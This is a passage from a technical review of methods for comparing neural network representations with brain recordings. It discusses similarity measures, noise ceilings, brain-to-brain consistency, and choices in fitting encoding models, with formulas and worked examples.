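|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.93 |
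| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.90 |
| Linear prediction | 2.02 | 0.81 |

Among the three measures that fit a mapping, d-prime falls as the mapping becomes more flexible. RSA, which fits no mapping, had the highest d-prime. A follow-up paper, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), added CKA, which scored 3.91, almost the same as RSA. Two versions of CCA scored only 1.55 and 1.02.

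These figures rest on the assumption that networks should look similar within a family and different across families. Wu and colleagues say in their 2025 discussion that this is a human intuition, and that networks from different families sometimes converge. If a convolutional network and a transformer have learned the same representation, a measure is correct to group them, but doing so lowers its d-prime. The follow-up gives some reason to doubt the family groupings. When the researchers fused all the measures into one map of the 35 networks, ResNets trained without labels landed closer to transformers trained without labels than to ordinary ResNets. The tests also used much better data than any brain experiment provides, with no noise, every unit available and about 50,000 images. A measure that separates families under these conditions may not separate them with recordings from a hundred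 noisy electrode sites.

### Agreement with behaviour

Networks' behaviour offers a way to judge similarity measures without relying on family labels. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested 19 networks on 20 image sets, some made of altered ImageNet pictures, such as silhouettes, and others drawn from new tasks, such as recognising flowers. For each set, they trained a linear readout from each network's features and recorded its decisions. They compared every pair of networks by behaviour (for example, by whether they got the same images wrong) and by representation, and correlated the two sets of similarities.

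| Measure | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear prediction does badly on both this test and Wu's, but the tests disagree about soft matching. In Bo and colleagues' experiments, soft matching was the best measure for telling convolutional networks from transformers, with a d-prime of 1.61. Behaviour hardly distinguished them, with the best behavioural comparison reaching a d-prime of 0.61. A measure can therefore separate architectures very well by picking up differences that have little effect on what the networks do.

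Even the weakest behavioural comparison separated trained from untrained networks with a d-prime of 1.68. Procrustes reached 3.73, but linear prediction reached only 0.55. Bo and colleagues explain that linear prediction scores low because trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones quite well. Their 19 networks included several with random weights, so I suspect that a good part of the correlations in the table comes from the contrast between trained and untrained networks. A different measure may be better for finer distinctions between trained networks.

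Their test also assumes a linear readout. If the brain reads only a few units at a time, the tuning of single units would matter more, and soft matching might track behaviour better than it did here.

### Rankings that change with the measure

When models are compared with brain data, the best-scoring model depends on the similarity measure. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a task that monkeys had performed, which required attending to either the colour or the motion of moving dots and ignoring the other. They then compared the networks with recordings from two frontal areas of the monkeys' brains. Different measures ranked the networks differently, and the results also differed on whether most networks beat simple baselines made from altered copies of the recordings. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Conclusions about Neural Network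 to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*.

*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* reports that the top two models in Brain-Score's overall ranking came only 71st and 75th on the neural scores alone. The overall order also depended on how the scores were combined. Averaging each model's ranks instead of its scores gave an order that correlated only 0.47 with the official one, while standardising the scores before averaging gave a correlation of 0.92. The benchmarks differ in their images, recordings and brain areas as well as in their measures, so we can't attribute all of this disagreement to the measures.

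A sharper disagreement concerns accuracy on ImageNet. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared only the part of a representation that helps to sort images into categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they reduced each system's responses to 25 principal components and found the axis that best separates the two categories. An image's position on that axis is its decision variable, and a car that lies close to the chairs is a doubtful case. They then correlated two systems' decision variables for the same images, separately within each category, corrected for noise by splitting the units into halves, and averaged over all pairs of categories. The score is unaffected by differences that are irrelevant to the categories, or by a general bias towards one answer.

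The recordings came from V4 and IT in two monkeys, with 100 neurons each and 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. The monkeys' decision variables correlated at 0.57 with each other, but those of 43 ImageNet networks correlated with the monkeys' at 0.29 on average. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Networks trained on much larger collections averaged 0.24. In recordings from a third monkey, the correlation between accuracy and similarity was −0.84.

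This agrees with the decline that Linsley and colleagues reported for IT and conflicts with the levelling off that Gokce and colleagues found. The measure is probably not the whole reason, because Qian and colleagues saw the same decline with a version of RSA that compares categories. But they used the last layer before the output in every network, whereas most rankings use whichever layer scores best. This layer may be more specialised for ImageNet's categories in the most accurate networks, and an earlier layer might match IT better.

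### Why strong features dominate the scores

A high score may also depend on only a small part of the information the neurons carry. Cloos and colleagues showed this with artificial data. They started with a matrix of random numbers, the same shape as a set of recordings, and adjusted the numbers step by step until the similarity score came close to 1. As the score rose, they checked how well a linear classifier could decode the task from the artificial data, for instance whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion.

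On recordings from the frontal eye field, the artificial data reached CKA scores near 1 but carried less information about the task than the real neurons. Linear regression without a penalty or held-out data failed in the same way, as did ridge regression with held-out data for some strengths of the penalty. No fixed threshold marked a good score. A Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough on one set of recordings, but another needed more than 0.8. The clearest failures come from a frontal area, not the ventral stream, but the mathematics behind them applies to any recordings.

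Suppose someone takes a dataset, replaces its kth principal component with noise of the same variance, and compares the result with the original. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component i, Cloos and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

where NBS, the normalised Bures similarity, is the alignment that remains after the best Procrustes rotation. CKA squares the variances, so weak components almost vanish from it. With three components that carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance, losing the weakest one lowers CKA only to 0.98 and NBS to 0.90. The angular version of Procrustes, which converts NBS into an angle, drops to 0.71. Procrustes is therefore much better at noticing that a weak component is missing. In real recordings the weak components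 are also the noisiest, so the same sensitivity has a cost.

This matters because weak components can be important. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that takes a list of 32 binary numbers and performs two tasks. The easy one is to report the value of a single input, and the hard one is to decide whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. The network learned both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

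Simple features take up more of a network's representation than hard ones, mostly for two reasons. Networks learn simple features earlier, and features learned early take up more of the representation. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, so its variance spreads over more directions. This makes RSA results misleading. A network that did both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to one that did only the easy task, and very different from one that did only the hard task. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look especially similar to one another.

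Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why such different architectures tie on brain data. They don't think a better measure would solve the problem. Strong features also dominate the correlations between single units that soft matching relies on, and a measure that weighted every direction equally would mostly compare noise. In their small network, for example, only two directions matter for the output.

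### The case for flexible mappings

So far the evidence favours strict measures. The best argument against them is that requiring a model's units to match neurons one to one holds the model to a standard that two human brains don't meet. The number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people, so no one-to-one pairing of two brains exists.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, turn this into a procedure. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps one animal's responses as accurately as possible onto another's in the same brain area. They propose finding this set from recordings of several animals, then using it to compare models with brains. A candidate set must predict one animal's area well from the same area in another animal, and it must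 not predict a different area equally well.

They first tried this on copies of one network that started from different random weights, treating each copy as an animal. Linear regression predicted one copy's layer from the same layer in another only moderately well. The cause was the activation function, the nonlinear step that turns each unit's summed input into its output. The copies were almost linearly related before that step but not after it. A mapping that undoes the step, applies a linear transformation and then redoes the step predicted almost as well as a seven-layer network trained for the purpose, and it was better at distinguishing the layers. Soft matching did poorly on both tests because it failed to recognise the same layer in two copies.

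The methods ranked in a similar order on data from real brains. In recordings from 31 mice, soft matching predicted worst, ridge regression did better, and an approximate version of the new mapping did best. In human fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, the new mapping had no advantage over ridge regression, perhaps because voxels blur the effect of the activation function. Ridge regression also separated the brain areas better than soft matching did.

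That last result conflicts with the 2026 paper of Wu and colleagues, who also used photographs and people from the Natural Scenes Dataset but found that RSA, CKA and soft matching separated areas better than linear prediction. The regression penalty may explain much of the conflict. Wu and colleagues describe their linear prediction as ordinary least squares, which has no penalty and overfits badly when there are about as many voxels as images, while Thobani and colleagues used ridge regression. The two groups also measured separation with different statistics. Each group's result for linear prediction may therefore apply only to the way it fitted the regression.

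Under the proposal, prediction should also work in both directions between model and brain, since any brain in a population can be mapped onto any other. Thobani and colleagues tested this on networks trained with an added spatial constraint that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. Ridge regression from the networks to human fMRI data barely distinguished them from networks without the constraint. Regression from the fMRI data to the networks distinguished them strongly, and favoured the networks with a moderate constraint. Regression from brain to network reveals features that the network has and the brain lacks, which regression from network to brain leaves unused.

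This measure also has weaknesses. An experiment records only a sample of the brain's units, so a model feature may seem absent from the brain only because it was not in the sample, a problem that Thobani and colleagues leave for future work. A layer with few distinct features is also easier to predict, whatever the predictor. A spatial constraint makes neighbouring units redundant, and this redundancy alone may explain some of the constraint's advantage.

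### Which measure for which question

A researcher who only wants to predict responses should use linear prediction on held-out images. The resulting scores are weaker evidence about mechanism, because they separate models poorly and because flexible fitting can make it harder to identify the model that generated the data. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit.

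For other questions the better choice depends on what should count as a match:

| Question | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do the network and the brain treat the same images as alike? | RSA or CKA | A few strong features decide the score |
| Do they also agree on weaker features? | Procrustes | Noise in the weak components lowers the score |
| Are single units tuned alike? | Soft matching, on electrode recordings | Two brains may not match by this standard |
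| Do they find the same images hard to categorise? | Decision variable correlation | The result holds only for the categories tested |
| Could the network pass for another individual's brain? | Regression in both directions, with a mapping chosen on pairs of brains | Too few recorded units to predict the network |

The order of models may change from one row to the next without either ranking being wrong. The safest approach is to pick the measure before seeing any scores and to report a second one that ignores different things. If Procrustes and linear prediction both put one network ahead, its lead does not depend on how freely the measure lets features mix. If only linear prediction puts it ahead, the network has the right information for predicting the recordings but may arrange it differently from the brain.

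## Estimating the highest score a model could reach

Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score on real recordings, on any measure, because a neuron or voxel responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. The score a perfect model would get is called the noise ceiling. Researchers use it to judge how much a model could still improve and to compare scores from clean and noisy recordings.

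### Why noise lowers every model's score

Some of the variation comes from the brain. Neurons fire somewhat unpredictably, activity unrelated to the picture is always going on, and attention wanders. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* left an image out of its ceiling estimate unless the person had pressed a response button at all three presentations, because someone who didn't press may not have been attending. Head movements, scanner noise and slow drifts in the signal add more variation during recording.

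In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) define noise as whatever would not recur if the measurement were repeated under the same conditions. If a picture always speeds up the heart, and this changes the fMRI measurement, the change counts as signal because a model could in principle predict it from the picture.

A network gives the same output every time it receives the same picture, so its predictions can't follow the noise. Take one recorded unit. Let $a_i$ be its average response to image i over endlessly many presentations, and let $y_i$ be its measured response, averaged over n presentations. If $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$ is the variance of $a$ across images and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance across presentations of one image, then a model's predictions $\hat{y}$ correlate with the measurements, apart from chance, at

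$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, y) = \mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}, a)\,\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}}$$

The square root depends only on the recordings, so noise lowers every model's score by the same proportion. A model that predicts $a$ exactly scores the square root. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no other function of the image can score higher, so the square root is the noise ceiling.

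### Splitting the repeats in half

Nobody can observe $a$ directly, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well repeated presentations agree. They split the n presentations of each image into two random halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across images. Each half has twice the noise variance of the full average, so the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + 2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}$$

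Solving this for the noise and substituting the result into the formula for the full average gives the Spearman-Brown correction:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published the Spearman-Brown formula in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a mental test becomes when it has more questions. Here, repeated presentations take the place of questions.

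Suppose the noise has twice the standard deviation of the signal and each image appears ten times. Two halves of five presentations each correlate at 0.56, the Spearman-Brown correction raises this to 0.71, and taking the square root gives an estimated maximum score of 0.85. Each random split gives a slightly different value, so researchers average over many. Maier and colleagues advise averaging after the correction but before taking the square root, because averaging at another point adds bias.

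*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, which includes a survey of the literature, reports that researchers most often leave out the square root when they interpret split-half reliability. The reliability, 0.71 in the example, is the largest share of variance that a model can explain, and its square root is the largest correlation the model can reach. Both halves of the data contain noise but a model's predictions don't, so a perfect model correlates with the data better than a repeat of the data would. A model with a correlation of 0.60 reaches 71% of the correct ceiling, but seems to reach 84% if the square root is left out. The same model explains 0.36 of the variance, which is 50% of the explainable variance, so papers that report correlations and papers that report variance can give quite different percentages for the same fit.

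### The signal-to-noise form

Three presentations don't divide into equal halves, and three is the most that any image received in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025), in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, describe how to estimate the variances directly instead. They start with responses rescaled so that each voxel's variance is 1. For every image they compute the variance of its three responses, dividing by n − 1 because dividing by n would understate it, and they average these variances over images to get the noise variance. The signal variance is 1 minus the noise variance, or zero if that is negative. With s as the signal's standard deviation divided by the noise's, the ceiling on explained variance is

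$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n}$$

This formula is another way to write the split-half reliability. For s = 0.5 and a single presentation, it gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | One presentation | Average of three | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 91% |

For s = 0.5, the highest possible correlations are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. Raising the ceiling on explained variance to 90% would take 36 presentations of each image. But each repeat uses scanning time that could have gone to a new image, and regressions need many images. One compromise is to repeat only a small test set. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, fMRI participants saw 100 of the images twelve times each, which gives a ceiling of 75% for s = 0.5.

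### Estimates that are too low or too high

Both methods count any change between presentations as noise, even when it is real and repeatable. A picture may evoke a different response once it is familiar, and a person's state may differ from one session to the next. The volunteers in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* did two different tasks while viewing images, and the researchers computed one signal-to-noise ratio from both. They acknowledge that this treats real effects of the task as noise and may understate the signal. Maier and colleagues derived the size of such errors and checked the result on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling. The estimate falls below the true ceiling, and the shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of presentations, so it is largest in datasets with only two or three.

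Other errors push the estimate up. Slow drifts that affect several presentations in the same way look like signal. In units with a weak signal, the estimated signal variance varies widely around a value near zero when there are few images. Setting the negative estimates to zero then makes the average too high. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* warns of similar problems when split-half correlations are close to zero or negative. It mentions a laboratory that routinely used the method with hundreds of images and about 50 presentations of each.

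With three presentations, some researchers adapt the split-half method. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain* correlates each presentation with the mean of the other two, applies the Spearman-Brown correction, and keeps the highest of the three results so that one noisy presentation doesn't lower the estimate. The correction assumes equal halves, so for s = 0.5 it would give 0.41 instead of 0.43. That error is small, but the highest of three noisy estimates will tend to be too high. Maier and colleagues recommend the variance method whenever the number of presentations is odd.

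If real changes between presentations are likely, the estimate is only a lower bound, and the true ceiling could lie anywhere between it and 1. Maier and colleagues advise reporting an interval in that case, from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling. For example, a correlation of 0.30 with an estimated ceiling of 0.65 would be reported as 0.30 to 0.46. The wide interval reflects the uncertainty about how close the model is to perfect.

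### Dividing scores by the ceiling

Within one recorded unit, dividing by the ceiling adds no information about which model is better. If two models score 0.18 and 0.20 on a voxel with a ceiling of 0.45, their normalised scores are 0.40 and 0.44. The division more than doubles both the gap between the models and the uncertainty in that gap.

Averaging over units is different, because units with low ceilings gain weight. In this invented example, two models predict two voxels:

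| | Voxel 1 (ceiling 0.9) | Voxel 2 (ceiling 0.3) | Mean raw score | Mean normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.420 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.405 | 0.65 |

Model A leads on the raw scores and model B on the normalised ones. Normalising gives voxel 2 three times the weight of voxel 1, and B's lead comes from a raw difference of 0.06 on voxel 2, which has the worse measurements. If the researchers had estimated voxel 2's ceiling at 0.2 instead of 0.3, B's lead would have doubled to 0.10. With a ceiling of 0.15, B's normalised score on that voxel would be 1.2. Normalised scores above 1 do occur, and *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) attributes them to random noise that lifts a voxel's measured correlation above its estimated maximum. Dividing the mean score by the mean ceiling is more stable and keeps A ahead, because both models'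 mean scores are divided by the same number.

The usual remedy is to leave out unreliable units. Without voxel 2, model A wins by 0.80 to 0.70, so the cut-off can determine the ranking. Gifford and colleagues kept voxels with s above 0.5. The researchers who made the dataset of synthetic images used 0.6 for most of their analyses. In a second fMRI dataset, one person had no V4 voxels above 0.5, so Gifford and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.4 for that person's V4. In the same dataset, four people saw each image five times and three saw it twice, so a voxel with s = 0.5 had a ceiling of 56% in the first group and 33% in the second.

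These choices are all reasonable, but scores for "V4" from different papers may come from quite different sets of voxels. The voxels that pass are also those that respond strongly to the chosen pictures, so a strict cut-off may remove the voxels on which models differ. It is safer to fix the cut-off before scoring any model and to check whether the ranking holds at a second cut-off.

### Lower and upper ceilings in RSA

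In RSA the ceiling usually comes from differences between people. A model has one RDM for everybody, but people's RDMs differ, so no single RDM can match them all. For rank correlations, the closest one is the ranking of their averaged ranks. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) gives this result and uses it to set limits for models of how people judge faces.

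The upper ceiling is the average correlation between each person's RDM and the mean of everyone's, including that person's. It overestimates the highest score a model could reach, because the mean contains some of the person's own noise, which no model could predict. The lower ceiling leaves the person out of the mean, and is too low because the mean still contains the other people's noise.

For example, suppose that everyone shares one underlying RDM and that each person's measured RDM has s = 0.5. A perfect model would correlate with each person at 0.45. The lower and upper ceilings are 0.36 and 0.55 with eight people, and 0.41 and 0.49 with twenty. The procedure in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model falls significantly below the lower ceiling. A model that doesn't may still be imperfect, because the lower ceiling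 is below a perfect model's score.

Researchers sometimes use the same two calculations for encoding models when each person sees or hears something only once. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* used them for spoken stories, because hearing a story a second time doesn't engage the same processes as the first. It included the tested person in the average, which should raise the ceiling and so lower the normalised scores.

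Maier and colleagues found that this ceiling can be too low. An encoding model fits separate weights for each person, but the average combines people whose brains are organised differently. In their simulations of such differences, the supposed upper ceiling fell below the true one with about eight or more people. RSA avoids this problem because it makes the same prediction for everyone.

### Another brain as the reference

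The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model of one individual could reach. Researchers who want to know whether a network is like a brain may care more about how well a second brain would score in the network's place. Feather and colleagues make this measure, called brain-to-brain consistency, the standard of success in their NeuroAI Turing Test. They observe that its published values are typically below the noise ceiling and often appear only in a paper's supplement.

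The test works with any similarity measure. Researchers compute the distance between every pair of individuals, then the distance between the model and each individual. The model passes if its distances are no larger on average than those between individuals, and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets. A model of one brain area needs to pass only the neural comparison, but a model of a whole organism must also pass on behaviour.

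Comparing two brains brings in noise from both, so the measure needs a correction. For RSA, with $A_1$ and $A_2$ as one animal's RDMs from two halves of its trials, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ as the other's, the corrected similarity is

$$\frac{\mathrm{RSA}(A_1, B_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{RSA}(A_1, A_2)\,\mathrm{RSA}(B_1, B_2)}}$$

If the animals had identical representations and only noise separated their recordings, this ratio would be close to 1. A network has no noise, so its reliability is 1. With regression, the fitted weights also pick up noise from the training responses. An ordinary noise ceiling, computed from repeats of the test images, does not correct for this noise, so Feather and colleagues fit the mapping twice, on separate halves of the trials, and include the agreement between the two sets of predictions in the correction.

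With few individuals, the test too easily finds no significant difference. Many monkey experiments have two animals, which gives two distances between animals and two between the model and an animal. A rank-sum test on two values against two can't produce a p-value below 1/6, even one-sided. A network with random weights would therefore pass the significance test, and only the comparison of averages could rule it out.

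Feather and colleagues report that the best models reach about 90% of brain-to-brain consistency on a widely used set of macaque IT recordings. They report similar figures for human fMRI responses to natural images and for mouse visual cortex, but models fall far short of brain-to-brain consistency in the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex. They conclude that the IT recordings are nearly exhausted as a benchmark and that the field needs new data more than small improvements on old data.

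That conclusion depends on how good the reference is. Feather and colleagues accept that brain-to-brain consistency measured from a limited sample is lower than its true value. In mouse visual cortex, it rose as researchers added images, and extrapolation suggested that it would keep rising if they recorded more neurons. A model that comes close to this reference may only be as accurate as predictions from a few dozen noisy neurons.

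### One other brain or many

The reference also depends on how many other brains it uses. A pairwise reference predicts one individual from one other, and a pooled reference predicts the individual from all the others together. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) calculated both for people in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*. Feather and colleagues suggest pooling when each animal has too few recorded neurons, since pooling gives the regression more neurons to predict from.

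Pooling people's responses would raise the reference even with perfect recordings. Suppose that half of the variance in each person's responses is common to everyone and half is specific to that person. Two people's responses would then correlate at 0.50. The average of seven other people would correlate with the eighth at 0.66, because averaging partly cancels out their individual differences. A model that captured only the common half would score 0.71, higher than any one person or the average of seven.

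A model can therefore exceed brain-to-brain consistency even when the analysis is correct, and models of video fMRI already do. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many guesses is better than most single guesses. In this example, a model that scores 0.60 is "as good as another brain" by the pairwise reference but not by the pooled one. Correcting for noise doesn't resolve this, because it removes measurement error but keeps real differences between people.

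A reference pooled across people seems better for claims about human vision in general, because it comes closer to what people share. Using it doesn't settle whether a model should also predict what is peculiar to one person. Maier and colleagues note that a ceiling based on repeated measurements of one person includes everything reproducible in that person, and that the ceiling would be lower if it included only what people share.

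### The room left for ranking models

Noise reduces both the models' scores and the differences between them. Suppose two models' predictions correlate with a voxel's noise-free responses at 0.80 and 0.90. With s = 0.5, the measured gap of 0.10 becomes about 0.045 with one presentation, 0.065 with three and 0.085 with ten. Gifford and colleagues tested their models on 515 images, which gives a correlation near 0.4 a standard error of roughly 0.04. In a single voxel with one presentation per image, the gap is therefore about as large as the standard error of either score. Averaging over many voxels reduces this uncertainty, but by less when the voxels share noise.

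Models far below the ceiling are hard to separate for the same reason. If two models reach 20% and 30% of a ceiling of 0.45, their raw scores are 0.09 and 0.135, and the standard error is as large as the gap. More presentations or more images could still reveal a difference between these models. They help much less when models are close to the ceiling, because the scores can differ only slightly. Two models at 0.97 and 0.99 of a perfect match would be only 0.013 apart after three presentations.

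Models can score above brain-to-brain consistency, so it is not an upper limit. If the best models predict a person's brain responses as well as another person's brain does, but reach only 60% of the noise ceiling, the benchmark can still rank them. The ranking may reflect how well each model's features can be fitted to one person's peculiarities. Comparing the models with the average of many other brains helps to check this. If that average also reaches only 60%, most of what remains is probably peculiar to that person. If it reaches 80%, the models are still missing something that people share.

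## Fitting encoding models, and how the number of images changes the ranking

Noise in the test responses lowers every model's score by the same proportion, but fitting an encoding model can raise one network's score more than another's. Researchers must choose which activations to use, how far to reduce their dimensionality, how strongly to penalize the weights, which layer to match with a brain area and which images to test on. The number of images matters as much as any of these choices.

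### From activations to a manageable set of features

A convolutional layer produces a stack of maps, one for each kind of feature it detects, with a value for every position in the image. Researchers can flatten the stack into one long list, which gives the 200,704 features of the ResNet-50 stage, or average each map over its positions, which leaves 1,024. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) tried both on monkey recordings and found that prediction errors were generally higher after averaging. Averaging discards where in the image each feature appeared, so it removes more information from a layer that represents position in detail than from one that has already discarded position.

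Encoding models fitted to films also have to account for the lag of the fMRI signal, which varies between voxels. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on encoding models for fMRI, copy every feature at several delays and let the regression weight each copy separately, so using four delays quadruples the number of weights.

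Ridge regression is possible even with a very large number of features, because its predictions depend on the features only through the P × P table of inner products between images, the same table that CKA uses. Canatar and colleagues could therefore fit layers with around a million features without reducing them. Most researchers reduce the features first to save memory and time, usually in one of two ways.

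One way is to keep the strongest principal components. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, computed each layer's components from its responses to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 1,000 components. This favours networks whose brain-relevant features also account for the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a feature can matter a great deal to a network yet account for little of its variance, so this step may discard features that a network shares with the brain.

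The other way is sparse random projection, which replaces the features with random weighted sums of them, most of the weights being zero. *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, which used vision networks to predict people's emotional reactions to pictures, gives the rule for how many sums a dataset needs. To keep every squared distance between P images accurate to within a fraction ε, the number of dimensions k must satisfy

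$$k \ge \frac{4\ln P}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

The formula doesn't include the size of the layer. For 3,000 images and a tolerance of 10%, k is 6,862, the number *System identification of neural systems* used. Inner products between images follow from the distances, so ridge regression gives nearly the same predictions before and after the projection. Unlike principal components, the projection doesn't depend on any particular set of photographs, so it is the safer choice for a ranking, though it needs several times more dimensions.

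### Setting the penalty without using the test images

Researchers need data other than the test images to choose the penalty strength λ. If they choose the λ that works best on the test images, those images have influenced the fit and the score will be too high.

Nested cross-validation chooses the regression's λ without using the test images. *System identification of neural systems* used a version in which an outer loop splits the images into five parts and holds out one for testing. With 3,000 images, that leaves 2,400 for training and 600 for testing. An inner loop splits the 2,400 into four parts, fits the regression with each candidate λ on three of them and measures the error on the fourth. The regression is then refitted on all 2,400 images, using the λ with the lowest average error, and predicts the responses to the 600 test images. The outer loop repeats this until every image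 has been in the test set once.

The list of candidate λ values matters too, because the right λ depends on the scale of the features. If a network's activations are ten times larger, λ has to be a hundred times larger to give the same predictions. *System identification of neural systems* tried five values from 0.01 to 100, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* tried 19 values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁹. A network with large activations may need a λ of 1,000, so a list that ends at 100 would give it too weak a penalty. Rescaling the features of every layer to a common variance reduces the problem, and it's easy to check whether the best λ is often at the end of the list.

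Researchers also differ in whether each recorded unit gets its own penalty. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* chooses λ separately for every voxel, which suits areas where some voxels are much noisier than others. Canatar and colleagues used a single penalty of 10⁻¹⁴, practically zero, for every layer and brain area. This worked for layers with far more features than images, but after they averaged the maps over positions, a few layers had unusually high errors, so they had to tune the penalty for each layer.

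### Choosing the layer

Studies usually keep each network's best layer. *System identification of neural systems* did this, and so did *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), an earlier study of the decline that Linsley and colleagues describe, which covered 135 networks.

Reporting the score of a network's best layer inflates the result if the same images are used to choose the layer and to compute its score. Each layer's measured score is its true score plus a chance error, and the highest of many measured scores is likely to have a positive error. Suppose that one network has 8 layers and another has 50, that every layer has a true score of 0.50, and that the chance errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the best layer will score 0.54 in the first network and 0.57 in the second, and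 the deeper network will lead by about 0.025 although all the layers are equally good.

Real layers are tested on the same images, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.9, the lead shrinks to about 0.008. That is still not negligible, because the scores of the networks in *System identification of neural systems* had a standard deviation of only 0.016 on Brain-Score's IT recordings.

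The number of candidates also depends on what counts as a layer. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* treats a convolution and the nonlinear step after it as two separate layers, which doubles the number of candidates in a typical network. *Only Brains Align with Brains* takes at most 15 equally spaced layers from each network. It chooses each network's layer using the training clips, averaging over the ten people, and reports that layer's score on 102 other clips. A deep network can then benefit from having more layers only if one of them really does predict the brain better.

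The choice of best layer can be unstable even when it is made fairly. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* compared ways of assigning seven layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, to voxels in people who watched a film. When the analysis kept only the best layer, small changes in accuracy could switch a voxel from one layer to another. Fitting all seven layers jointly with one penalty gave smoother results but pushed the assignments towards the middle layers, because ridge regression spreads the weight across all the layers. Banded ridge regression, which gives each layer its own penalty, reduced this bias. For ranking networks, a joint fit removes the need to choose a layer, but it doesn't show whether any single layer resembles the brain area.

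A network can also become adapted to the test images without any selection of layers. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a method for changing a trained network's weights step by step while keeping its function the same. The researchers started from the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, and steered its IT score down to 0.618 and up to 0.719, a difference of 0.101. On images and recording sites not used in the steering, the difference was only 0.039, so more than half of it was specific to the data that guided the changes. The rest held up on new data, which means that two networks with the same function can have reliably different scores.

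Test images can also closely resemble training images. The 3,200 pictures in Brain-Score's IT recordings show only 64 objects, in different positions, sizes and orientations. A random split therefore puts pictures of nearly every object in both the training set and the test set, so the score measures how well the regression predicts responses to new views of familiar objects. Holding out whole objects would be a harder test, and holding out whole categories would be harder still.

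### A small model against a large one

The number of training images affects models differently because some need to estimate more weights than others. A toy case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the part of a neuron's response that depends on the image has a variance of 1. Model A has 10 features, which could account for 60% of that variance if the weights were perfect. Model B has 200 features, which could account for 90%. Both use ordinary least squares, with no penalty. If P now counts only the training images, the expected squared error on a new image is

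$$\text{error} = \sigma^2\,\frac{P-1}{P-M-1}$$

where σ² is the variance that the model's features can't capture plus the variance of the noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give a proof for independent, normally distributed features and at least M + 2 training images. The fraction is the cost of estimating M weights from P images. With 1,000 images, it multiplies A's error by 1.01 and B's by 1.25.

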